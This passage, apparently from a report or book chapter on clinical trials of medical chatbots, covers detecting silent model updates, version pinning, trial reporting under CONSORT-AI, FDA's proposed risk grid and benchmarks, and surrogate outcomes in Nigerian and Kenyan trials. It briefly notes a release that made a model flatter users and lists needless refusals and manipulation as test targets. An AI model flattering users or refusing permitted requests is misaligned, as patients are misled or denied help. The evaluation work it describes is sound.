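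If the advice chatbot stops asking about warning signs, patients lose the benefit even if the model is still able to ask. Whether it is still able matters when developers try to repair the damage, because a new system prompt can restore a lost behaviour but not a lost ability. Developers can try several prompts on the new version, and if one brings back the old results, the ability was still there. If none does, the ability may be gone, or they may not have found the right prompt.

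This study measured how much could change for people who used GPT-4 under its undated name. It is not evidence that a snapshot changed silently, because OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots as different versions.

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

The simplest check is to send the system the same prompts on a schedule and score the replies. For the advice chatbot, researchers might write 500 patient messages, run them before the trial to set a baseline, and repeat them every night. Suppose that 90% of the replies recommend the right level of care at baseline and 85% do on some later night. The standard error of the difference is

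√(2 × 0.875 × 0.125/500) = 0.021

where 0.875 is the average of the two rates. The fall of 5 points is 2.4 standard errors (z = 2.4), which is beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. But both scores contain some luck, so a true fall from 90% to 85% would cross the threshold only about two times in three.

Comparing the replies prompt by prompt is usually more sensitive. If 40 of the 500 replies went from right to wrong and 15 went from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by 5 points, but now z = (40 − 15)/√(40 + 15) = 3.4. This comparison also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between the two snapshots, but 12.2% of its answers changed. To interpret such a figure, researchers need to know how often answers change when the model doesn't. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on an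 opinion survey, where 27% of its answers differed between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March snapshot and 7.0% between two runs of the June one.

A nightly test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if nothing changes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each night's test needs a threshold of about 3.8 standard errors. With the simple comparison of the two scores, a single night's test would then detect the fall from 90% to 85% only about 8% of the time. Because an update usually stays in place, researchers can pool several nights. Comparing seven nights with a seven-night baseline gives z = 6.3 for the same fall, which is easy to detect, but the alarm may come a week late.

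Leshin and colleagues use e-values, which let evidence accumulate from test to test. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the analyst keeps a running product of the e-values. If each one is valid given the results before it, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 without a real change, no matter how many nights the monitoring lasts.

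Scored prompts can detect only changes in what they measure. For example, OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process in April 2025. An overall score can also rise while an important part of it falls. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) tested two versions of Claude 3.5, labelled July and October. The overall score rose from 69.7 to 75.2, mainly because of a set of translated research questions that the researchers consider their least reliable. The emergency medicine score fell from 94.6% to 90.7%, about 2.3 standard errors if the 464 questions are independent. Moëll and colleagues expect that hospitals will need to run such a benchmark before they update a model.

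### Comparing distributions of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method that needs no answer key. Researchers collect replies to the same prompts from the old and new systems, or from one system on two dates, and measure how similar the replies are. They then use a two-sample test to judge whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

The software measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of old replies, over pairs of new replies, and over mixed pairs with one of each. The test statistic is the old average plus the new average minus twice the mixed average. Suppose two old replies match in 12 positions on average, two new replies also match in 12, and a mixed pair matches in 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If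 nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

A permutation test is one way to estimate how large a value could arise by chance. The software pools the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If four of the 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

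In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect reduced precision or watermarking, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as generated. It was much weaker at detecting the smallest reduction in precision, from 32 bits to 16. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

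The distribution of a model's replies can change without the replies getting worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' replies explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. With enough replies, the test will also detect changes too small to matter to any patient. It therefore works best as an alarm that prompts researchers to run the scored medical cases.

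Leshin and colleagues built a continuous monitor on the same principle that sends 800 very short requests in each check. They tested it on a system they controlled, changing the model family, the version, the serving software, the precision and the temperature in separate experiments. The next hourly check detected every change except a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect.

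### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, and these probabilities carry far more information than the reply. If an update lowers the probability of the word "today" from 60% to 58%, researchers who see only the chosen word need about 9,500 replies from each version to have 80% power to detect the difference. If they can see the probability, a few requests may be enough.

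Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the reported log probabilities. Rounding makes these fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them over a batch of requests and compares two batches with a permutation test. It detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues and $332 for a set of algebra questions.

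The low cost allowed the team to monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a service would have about a 35% chance of changing at least once during a six-month trial. The rate varied widely between providers. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes in 6.9 service-years, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a rate as high as about 0.4 a year. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed small changes. They also had no independent confirmation of the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to discuss them, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

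The method also works only on services that return probabilities. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Because the method checks only the first token after "x", it is also unlikely to detect a new safety filter for medical questions or a router that sends difficult messages to another model.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in services that return only text. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and the team found suitable inputs for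 most of the services they tried.

### What version pinning covers

Version pinning means fixing a study to one dated snapshot of a model. Suppliers that offer snapshots imply that the model behind each name will stay the same, but customers have no practical way to verify this without tests like those above. Chauvin and colleagues checked one GPT-4o snapshot on OpenAI's service hourly for several months and found no change.

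A snapshot fixes the model's weights. Researchers who use it through an API can also fix the system prompt, the temperature and the retrieved documents. The supplier still controls the routing, the serving software, the hardware and any separate safety filter. Pinning a snapshot would not have prevented the faults at Anthropic in 2025, which were all in these supplier-controlled parts.

A model's stability also depends on which company hosts it. At its peak, Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but it never affected more than 0.18% of those made through Amazon's cloud service. Leshin and colleagues monitored an open model, Kimi K2, at several companies in November 2025. The service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while almost every check of another company's service triggered an alarm. In December they detected a change at a third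 company, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

Open-weight models can still change without notice when someone else runs them. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 were in open-weight models. Researchers can come closest to a fixed treatment by running an open model themselves and keeping its weights, software and hardware unchanged, but the trial then tests a model that the health service may not want to buy.

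Pinning also ends when the supplier withdraws the snapshot. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. Retirement dates differ between suppliers and models, so researchers should check before recruiting that the snapshot will be available until the trial's analysis is finished.

Once a snapshot is gone, nobody can repeat the study or extend it with more participants. If a patient came to harm after a strange reply, investigators cannot resend the message to find out whether the reply was rare or typical. They also cannot run the old and new versions side by side. Reviewers who combine studies lose information too. Johnson and colleagues could not say how much of the variation between the studies in their review came from model versions rather than differences in prompts, patients or tasks.

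Researchers can save some of this in advance. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping transcripts or a frozen sample of representative outputs when a supplier updates its system continuously. Before the supplier retires a snapshot, a team could run a few hundred of its participants' opening messages ten or more times each and store the replies. The team could still compare later models with the old version, because the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues needs only samples of the old version's output. The stored replies cannot show how the old version would have continued a new conversation.

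### When a change comes halfway through a trial

If an alarm goes off during the trial, the researchers first need to date the change. A clear result from a nightly test places it within a day. If the alarm depended on a week of pooled results and the trial recruits 20 people a day, up to 140 participants may have used either version. Saved transcripts can sometimes narrow the window, for example if replies suddenly became shorter. The supplier may be able to give the exact time, but some of the companies that Chauvin and colleagues contacted would not say whether anything had changed.

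The researchers also need to know whether the change matters to patients. They can rerun the scored cases and have doctors compare the old and new advice without knowing which version produced each reply. If the new version gives dangerous advice, the researchers should stop offering it immediately. They may be able to resume with the old version if it is still available.

Otherwise they should follow the rule in the protocol. If it has none, people who have not seen the results by group should choose one and record their reasons. Under the rule suggested earlier for the advice chatbot, the main analysis excludes everyone randomised after the change, in both groups, because excluding only the later chatbot users would mean comparing groups recruited at different times. If the trial planned 600 people per group and the change came after 60% had joined, the standard error of the difference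 would rise from 2.9 to 3.7 percentage points, and the smallest improvement the trial has 80% power to detect would rise from about 8 points to about 10. The team could also keep randomising people to the new version and to usual care, which gives each version its own controls. Combining the two periods would then require a design that allows for the change.

Excluding participants recruited after the update works when each participant has only one conversation. In a trial of a chatbot that patients use for months, most participants already enrolled will also use the new version. Their outcomes up to the date of the change still reflect only the old version, so it helps to measure outcomes at several points, not only at the end.

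## What a trial report must state for the treatment to be identified

A clinic that reads a trial report knows which snapshot, system prompt and settings the participants used only if the report states them. Ko and colleagues checked reports of medical trials of generative AI and found that most leave out details a reader would need to identify the treatment.

### What 73 trials reported

Their review, published in October 2026, covers randomised trials in which patients, health workers or members of the public used generative AI for a medical purpose. They searched three databases for trials published from 2022 to 3 April 2026, and in August they followed up citations to find any they had missed. They found 73 trials, described in 74 reports, with 24,150 participants and a median of 100 per report. All but one of the reports concerned a language model, and half an off-the-shelf commercial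 product.

The reviewers rated each report against the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general CONSORT checklist for trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). They broke each item into yes-or-no questions and counted it as reported only if every applicable answer was yes.

| What CONSORT-AI requires authors to describe | Reports that did so in full |
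|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 98.6% |
| The system's output | 94.6% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| Whether and how others can obtain the system or its code | 41.9% |
| Errors the system made | 36.5% |
| What part people played in handling the inputs | 33.8% |
| The version of the algorithm | 23.0% |
| How the inputs were obtained and selected | 12.2% |
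| Minimum requirements for the inputs | 4.1% |
| What happened to poor-quality or missing inputs | 0% |

CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, but Ko and colleagues checked trial reports for it and found it in 27.0% of them. Prompt reporting is also incomplete outside trials. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review of eight studies, found none that gave its prompts in full.

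Some of these figures understate how much was reported because the scoring was all-or-nothing. To get full credit for the version, a report had to name it and state whether earlier supporting studies used the same one and whether it changed during the trial. A report that named an exact snapshot but didn't mention changes got only partial credit, so the share of reports that named a version may be well above 23.0%.

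In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewers averaged the share of questions each report answered. The score for how teams obtained their inputs rose from 12.2% to 46.2%, the score for people's role in handling them rose from 33.8% to 68.7%, and the score for poor-quality inputs rose only from 0 to 5.3%. Strict scoring therefore explains much of the low score for obtaining inputs but almost none of the zero for poor-quality inputs. The reviewers wrote the questions, and nobody has validated them.

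### Careless reporting or an unsuitable checklist?

Ko and colleagues argue that these gaps have different causes and need different remedies. If authors ignore an item that applies to their trial, journals can enforce the checklist. Enforcement won't help if the item assumes a kind of system the authors did not test, or if the checklist has no item for something that matters, such as the system prompt.

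The reviewers compared the nine trial reports that cited CONSORT-AI with the other 65. Those citing it reported 64.0% of applicable items in full, against 46.6% for the rest. After correction for multiple tests, the difference remained for two items, access to the system or its code and people's part in handling inputs. The reviewers conclude that authors can report these two items when they follow the checklist. They found no such difference for the system's version or for how teams obtained their inputs, and conclude that following the checklist isn't enough for those items.

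Nine reports are too few to support the second conclusion. Only 17 of the 74 reports described the version in full. Even before the correction, the difference would have been significant only if at least five of the nine were among those 17. The argument for a mismatch therefore has to be based on what the items require.

That argument is strong for inputs. CONSORT-AI was written with data such as scans in mind, and a trial team can set a minimum resolution for scans before recruitment and reject blurred ones. No comparable threshold exists for a patient's message such as "my stomach feels funny", and nobody can screen the message before it reaches the model because the patient writes it during the conversation. But reviews of trials of conventional AI have also found that reports rarely describe how researchers handled poor-quality inputs, so the mismatch is probably not the whole explanation.

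The rating of how teams obtained their inputs gave full credit only to trials that used templates or set instructions, or had staff check what went into the system. A report stating that participants typed whatever they liked could not get full credit, even though it tells readers how the inputs arose. The 12.2% therefore partly measures how many teams restricted the inputs. Only one of the 38 reports with lay users got full credit. Ko and colleagues recommend that authors say whether users wrote freely, filled in a template or went through a clinician, and describe any system prompt or filter that acted on the message before the model answered.

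CONSORT-AI's version item covers updates that the trial team knows about. In their explanation of the item, Liu and colleagues tell authors to report any change of version during the trial and the reason for it. They left out systems that learn continuously because in 2020 they knew of no tangible examples in healthcare. CONSORT-AI does not cover updates made without the team's knowledge, and its reference to a single "AI algorithm" fits poorly with a product that combines a model, a system prompt and a search tool.

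An extension of CONSORT for generative AI would address this, but Ko and colleagues describe it as future work and mention no group that has started one. Groups that plan an extension can register it with the EQUATOR Network. CONSORT-AI took 16 months from registration to publication, so an extension begun now would come too late for many trials already recruiting. CONSORT's executive group also plans to reduce the number of extensions, since too many may confuse authors.

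### A minimum specification

Trial teams can assemble most of what they need to report from existing guidance. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers the version, the dates of use and the settings. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is for clinical studies of generative models, covers the prompts and the parts of the system other than the main model. Neither was written for randomised trials, unlike the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which add the control group and how much each group used AI.

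| What authors should state | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|
| Model name and dated snapshot | Applying the result to another model with the same name |
| Dates of use and any known changes | Taking an average over two versions for the effect of one |
| Access through an app or an API | Assuming that the public app behaves like the system in the trial |
| System prompt, word for word | Crediting the model with an effect of its instructions |
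| Temperature and other settings | Expecting the same replies from a product with different settings |
| Retrieval sources, tools and any other models | Crediting the model with facts that it looked up |
| How participants wrote their messages, and any training | Expecting untrained patients to do as well as trained ones |
| Unusable messages, refusals and missing replies | Taking the result when the chatbot worked for the result of offering it |
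| What the control group used, including other AI | Blaming the chatbot for a small difference when the controls had one too |
| How much the treatment group used the system | Taking the effect of offering the chatbot for the effect of using it |

The control group matters more than it would in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot. If a chatbot adds 5 percentage points and 30% of the controls use an equally good one on their own, the measured difference will be only 3.5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking actual use in both groups, for example with activity logs or screen recordings.

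A team that follows only one of these documents may still omit details needed to identify the treatment. Gallifant and colleagues apply their item on temperature and other settings to studies that develop or evaluate a model, but not to those in their separate category for evaluations in healthcare settings, where many clinical trials belong. The categories can overlap, but a team that chose only the healthcare one could complete the checklist without reporting the temperature. None of the 33 guidelines is mainly about naming the model's version, although the paper's sample disclosure wording includes it.

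When a supplier doesn't reveal the exact version of its system, Patil and colleagues advise authors to report the supplier's own label, the exact dates of use and any changes the supplier announced during the study. Readers can then check those dates against later news of an update or a fault, though these details don't fully identify the system.

Miao and colleagues also want authors to publish every prompt they tried, with its results, and to choose between prompts using cases they keep out of the final test. Suppose a team tries twenty prompts on 100 cases each, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 72%. If the scores vary independently, the best one will average about 80%. This selection can inflate the benchmark score that the team cites as its reason for running a trial, but not the trial's main result, because the trial's participants are new.

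Once authors have stated these details, they can word their conclusion to match. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. A conclusion such as "AI improves triage" leaves most of them empty. The paper treats disclosure as the lowest of four levels of openness, below sharing the materials, having someone verify them and testing whether the findings can be repeated.

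### A stricter threshold for new claims

The same paper recommends a significance threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for novel claims about what AI causes. It argues that early studies set precedents in a young field, where researchers also have many ways to analyse their data.

If 100 of 1,000 new claims about AI are true, trials with 80% power will confirm 80 of the true ones. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the trials will also support about 45 of the 900 false claims, so 36% of the positive findings will be wrong. At 0.005, they will support four or five false claims, and about 5% of the positive findings will be wrong.

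A stricter threshold makes it a little harder to keep the treatment fixed, because keeping the power at 80% takes about 70% more participants, which lengthens recruitment. The advice chatbot trial needed 600 people per group to detect an improvement from 43% to 51%, and would need about 1,020 under the stricter threshold. At 20 recruits a day, recruitment would take 102 days instead of 60. At the average rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured across commercial services, the chance of at least one such change during recruitment would rise from 13% to 21%.

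Most existing trials are far too small for a significance threshold of 0.005. The paper advises teams without better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group at that threshold. The median report in the review by Ko and colleagues had 100 participants in total.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows that weaker p-value thresholds may suit direct replications and preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The chatbot trial would qualify for this exemption if it recruited the 1,020 people per group needed to meet the stricter threshold. The paper also recommends treating p-values as continuous evidence rather than as pass or fail, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed threshold. The stricter threshold is reasonable for a first claim that could change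 policy, but meeting it doesn't make up for omitting the model version or prompt from the report, because a very small p-value doesn't show which system produced the effect.

### A trial that named its snapshot

A trial report can identify its model precisely in a few words. For example, researchers running a trial at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria used the snapshot o1-mini-2024-09-12 in all cases, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), the American Economic Association's register of trials.

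A community health worker saw each patient and drafted a care plan in the electronic record. The model commented on the draft, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic, who also examined and treated the patient, assessed the plans from before and after the feedback in random order, without knowing which was which. The treatment was one round of written feedback from a named model snapshot, and the comparison was the same worker's plan before the feedback.

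Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after reading the model's feedback. Academic doctors who later reviewed a subset of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's help, workers ordered fewer tests that came back negative for malaria, but more that came back negative for urinary infections or anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases.

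Because the researchers named the model as o1-mini, not just "ChatGPT", readers can compare this disappointing result with other evidence about it. o1-mini scored highest of the 16 ChatGPT models compared on care-seeking advice, as described earlier. The tasks differ, but that score makes it hard to argue that the Nigerian team simply picked one of the weaker models of its time.

Dates were also useful in this trial, which ran from 30 January to 26 May 2025. Until 24 February, a fault meant that doctors did not see the two plans in properly random order. The team discarded the doctors' assessments from those weeks, which left 491 of 660 visits, and kept the laboratory results from all 660. A team that recorded the date of a model update could separate its data in the same way.

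The snapshot's name appears in a January 2026 update to the registration, made after the trial had ended. The update records which snapshot the researchers used but does not show that they had committed to it in advance. The registration entry describes how they developed the prompt and links to the study's program files, but it does not quote the prompt.

### Pooling studies that all say "GPT-4"

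Incomplete reports also make it harder to combine studies in a review. Johnson, Leung and their colleagues reviewed language models in mental health care, pooling four studies under the name GPT-4 and four under GPT-3.5. In a letter in *JMIR AI*, *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected that several snapshots with different behaviour had carried the name GPT-4 over the period the review covered, so the pooled figure matched no system that a clinician could use. Studies that named the model only as "ChatGPT" were even harder to classify, because OpenAI added GPT-4o to the free service in May 2024.

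Zhang also wrote that the reviewers had not extracted testing dates, but Johnson and colleagues replied that they had. An appendix to their review gives the date of each study or marks it as not reported, and gives the exact model snapshot for several. They added that treatments in a meta-analysis are rarely identical, and agreed that their finding of a higher pooled sensitivity for GPT-4 was descriptive and did not show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5.

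Both sides accept that I², the usual estimate of how much of the variation between studies' results goes beyond chance, can't be used to determine how much the model version matters. Suppose two studies of an early snapshot find sensitivities of 90% and 88%, and two of a later snapshot find 76% and 74%. I² may be high, but if the early studies recruited outpatients and the later ones inpatients, the drop could come from the patients, the model or both.

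Zhang's practical suggestions would help only a little. Publication dates rule out only versions released later. A study published in September 2023 cannot have used a snapshot from that November, but one published in 2025 might have used any older version. Zhang also proposed a sensitivity analysis of the studies that reported no version. Johnson and colleagues did not offer to run one. With only four studies under each name, leaving out even two would make the pooled estimate very imprecise.

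## Whether competency tests can stand in for trials

Even a perfectly reported trial covers only one configuration of an AI system, and the supplier may retire that version of the model soon after the results appear. New doctors sit exams and practise under supervision before seeing patients alone, without a randomised trial of each doctor. In August 2026 FDA asked whether it could evaluate medical devices built on generative AI in a similar way.

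FDA put the idea to the public in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper is not draft or final guidance, does not propose a policy change, and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for what it describes. Formal policy could be years away. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance came years later.

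### The risk grid

FDA would ask for more evidence where the risk is higher, and it proposes to judge risk on two axes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions to FDA, describes both with FDA's own examples. The first axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. At the next, it gives information that directs action, such as advice to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest it is fully autonomous. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

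Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although the software only gives information. When software acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

The advice chatbot would sit fairly high, because it directs people and some of them have emergencies. Adding "talk to your doctor" to its replies would not lower its position. The developer also could not make it safe by having it send everyone to hospital, because FDA would count unnecessary escalation as harm too.

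Developers cannot yet tell from the grid how much evidence to collect. Covington points out that FDA has not matched the grid's regions to levels of evidence or to the three existing risk classes for medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for objective criteria and worked examples in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that companies will design products around the boundaries if a small change in position greatly changes the requirements. It also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. FDA does so because patients can't check the output, which is true of most people who would use the advice chatbot.

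### Ten elements of a benchmark

The proposed evaluation starts with tests that involve no patients. Developers would test the finished device as they intend to deploy it, not just the underlying model. FDA lists ten elements, and developers would choose among them according to the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Slow or excessive escalation, false reassurance |
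| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Manipulation by users, drift over a long conversation, needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
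| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure on the patient |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Changes across repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Differences by dialect, accent, literacy or demographic group |
| Agents | Acting with tools | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check |

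The robustness element covers sampling variance and prompt sensitivity. An FDA advisory committee recommended measuring repeatability and reproducibility before a device reaches the market, along with rates of error and fabrication. But a robustness score must also compare outputs with correct answers, because a model can be consistently wrong, as in the emergency simulation by Jarrett and colleagues.

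FDA acknowledges that publicly available benchmarks have weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare devices directly. But it would also give every developer the same target to train for, so somebody would have to keep writing new questions and keep them secret.

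Scoring is difficult too. FDA would want any judge, including a language model, to be independent of both the device's developer and the model's developer. An independent judge can still be inaccurate, and Messing's results showed how much a safety score can depend on the choice of judge. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) argues for using human experts, who can pick up subtle cues and context that are hard to capture with automated measures.

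### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

FDA accepts that benchmarks may not establish how a device performs in clinical use, and describes five ways to confirm benchmark results. These methods are listed below in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure. FDA would not require a prospective study of every device.

| Method | What researchers do | What would remain unknown about the advice chatbot |
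|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on stored inputs from real patients | How people would have answered its questions |
| Shadow deployment | Run it alongside live care and hide its outputs | Whether anyone would have followed its advice |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors use it | Whether real patients describe symptoms as well as actors do |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases | Whether the patients fared better than they would have otherwise |
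| Prospective study | Follow people who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial | With a randomised control group, mainly how far the result carries over |

Shadow deployment is realistic and nearly free of risk. Suppose a nurse answers calls to an advice line while a chatbot reads the same transcript and records what it would have recommended. If their recommendations match in 92% of calls, replacing the nurse's recommendation with the chatbot's could change the outcome, for better or worse, in at most 8%.

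Agreement on 92% of calls doesn't show whether the nurse or the chatbot was right in the other 8%. The records contain what happened after the nurse's advice, but nobody can observe what would have happened after the chatbot's. Clinicians can review those calls and judge which advice was better, but their opinion is not an outcome. Because the chatbot runs silently, it also can't ask its own questions. It has to use the answers to the nurse's questions, which may be better or worse than the ones it would have obtained. This hardly matters for software that reads scans, but it removes much of what researchers want to test in software that holds conversations.

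The Chamber of Commerce asks FDA for examples of when shadow evaluation would be reliable enough to support a decision. A reasonable answer would separate devices whose output leads directly to an action from devices whose effect depends on how someone responds.

### The comparison with doctors

FDA says its approach is inspired "at a high level" by the training and evaluation of physicians. It cites Patel and Blumenthal (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine* for the comparison. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting as the parts of the medical model that FDA has in mind.

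The argument rests on four premises. Nobody can test a doctor on every possible case, or a device that accepts free text on every possible message. Doctors may still practise once they have passed tests on a sample of cases and worked under supervision. Their results on the sample are informative because doctors will use the same knowledge and judgment in later decisions. Checks during practice catch some of those who fall short. If all four premises hold for a device, similar evidence should be enough to let patients use it.

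The premise about open-ended inputs is true, and it also applies to trials. A trial with 600 people in the chatbot group samples only 600 conversations.

The argument from doctors to devices is weaker than it looks, because a medical licence shows only that a doctor can deliver care, while separate trials have shown that many of the treatments work. Supporters of the comparison can reply that a chatbot that recommends established care relies on those same trials, so its developer needs to show only that it picks the right care for each patient, which is a matter of competence. This is a good reply for a device that advises a clinician or carries out the decision itself. It is less convincing for the advice chatbot, because its benefit depends on whether frightened or sceptical people act on what it writes, which the treatment trials did not test.

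Test results predict performance only on cases like those in the test. Examiners can assume that a human candidate has many abilities they don't test, such as noticing that a patient has stopped making sense, but a model may lack them. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, observes that AI devices often do well in testing but less well on real patients whose data differ from the development data. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of exam cases right, but one real message in ten is of a kind the exam leaves out, and it gets only half of those right. Its accuracy on real messages is then 90.5%. Adding a thousand similar cases to the exam would only make the testers more confident in the 95% figure.

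The natural remedy is to draw test cases from real messages and renew them often. Retrospective evaluation and monitoring could both supply such cases. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because people write differently to a chatbot than to a nurse, and their writing will change again once they are used to the chatbot.

Errors are also more likely to affect many patients at once when everyone uses the same model. Suppose 10,000 people a year have a rare and dangerous set of symptoms, and each doctor has a 2% chance of mishandling them. If the patients see different doctors, about 200 will get poor care, give or take 14. If they all use one model that has a 2% chance of consistently mishandling these symptoms, the expected number is still 200, but the actual number will probably be either zero or 10,000. Asking the model again also helps less than seeing a second doctor, because the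 model may repeat its mistake.

A shared error is easier to correct because engineers can fix it everywhere at once, whereas separate mistakes by 200 doctors have to be corrected one by one. It is also easier to find, since a tester who tries the right case a few times will see it. These advantages matter less the longer the error goes unnoticed.

The comparison with medical licensing is weakest when models change, because a licensed doctor will be much the same next month, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. But frequent changes also give competency tests their greatest advantage over trials. Developers can repeat a large automated benchmark on a new version in hours or days, while no medical board could re-examine every doctor that often. For a system that changes several times a year, such a test is far more practical than a year-long trial, provided that its scores help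 predict what happens to patients.

### When a better score is not a better outcome

A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Relying on surrogates has led doctors to give harmful treatments. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers later ran a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on placebo.

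In that case the drugs improved the surrogate but harmed patients by another route. A surrogate can also mislead because it accompanies good outcomes without causing them, as tidy medical notes might. Or it may affect health so weakly that a large gain in the surrogate produces only a tiny gain in health.

A trial published in June 2026 looked for that gain in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. All used the electronic medical record, 52 with help from a language model and 51 without. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which combined several kinds of event that experts adjudicated.

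The officers who had the model produced better documentation and treatment plans, but treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in their group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

An odds ratio below 1 favours the model, although the raw percentages slightly favour the control group. Neither the odds ratio nor the raw difference is distinguishable from no effect. Adjustment can reverse a small difference when the two groups of officers saw different kinds of patients or worked in different places, and with only 103 officers some imbalance is likely. The comparison is also missing 344 patients, more than the 196 treatment failures it contains, so differences in who went missing could have affected the result too.

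### How much the Kenyan trial could detect

Nearly ten thousand patients sounds like plenty, but treatment failure was rare. The confidence interval shows how much information the trial contained. On the logarithmic scale, the standard error is

(ln 1.08 − ln 0.55)/3.92 = 0.172

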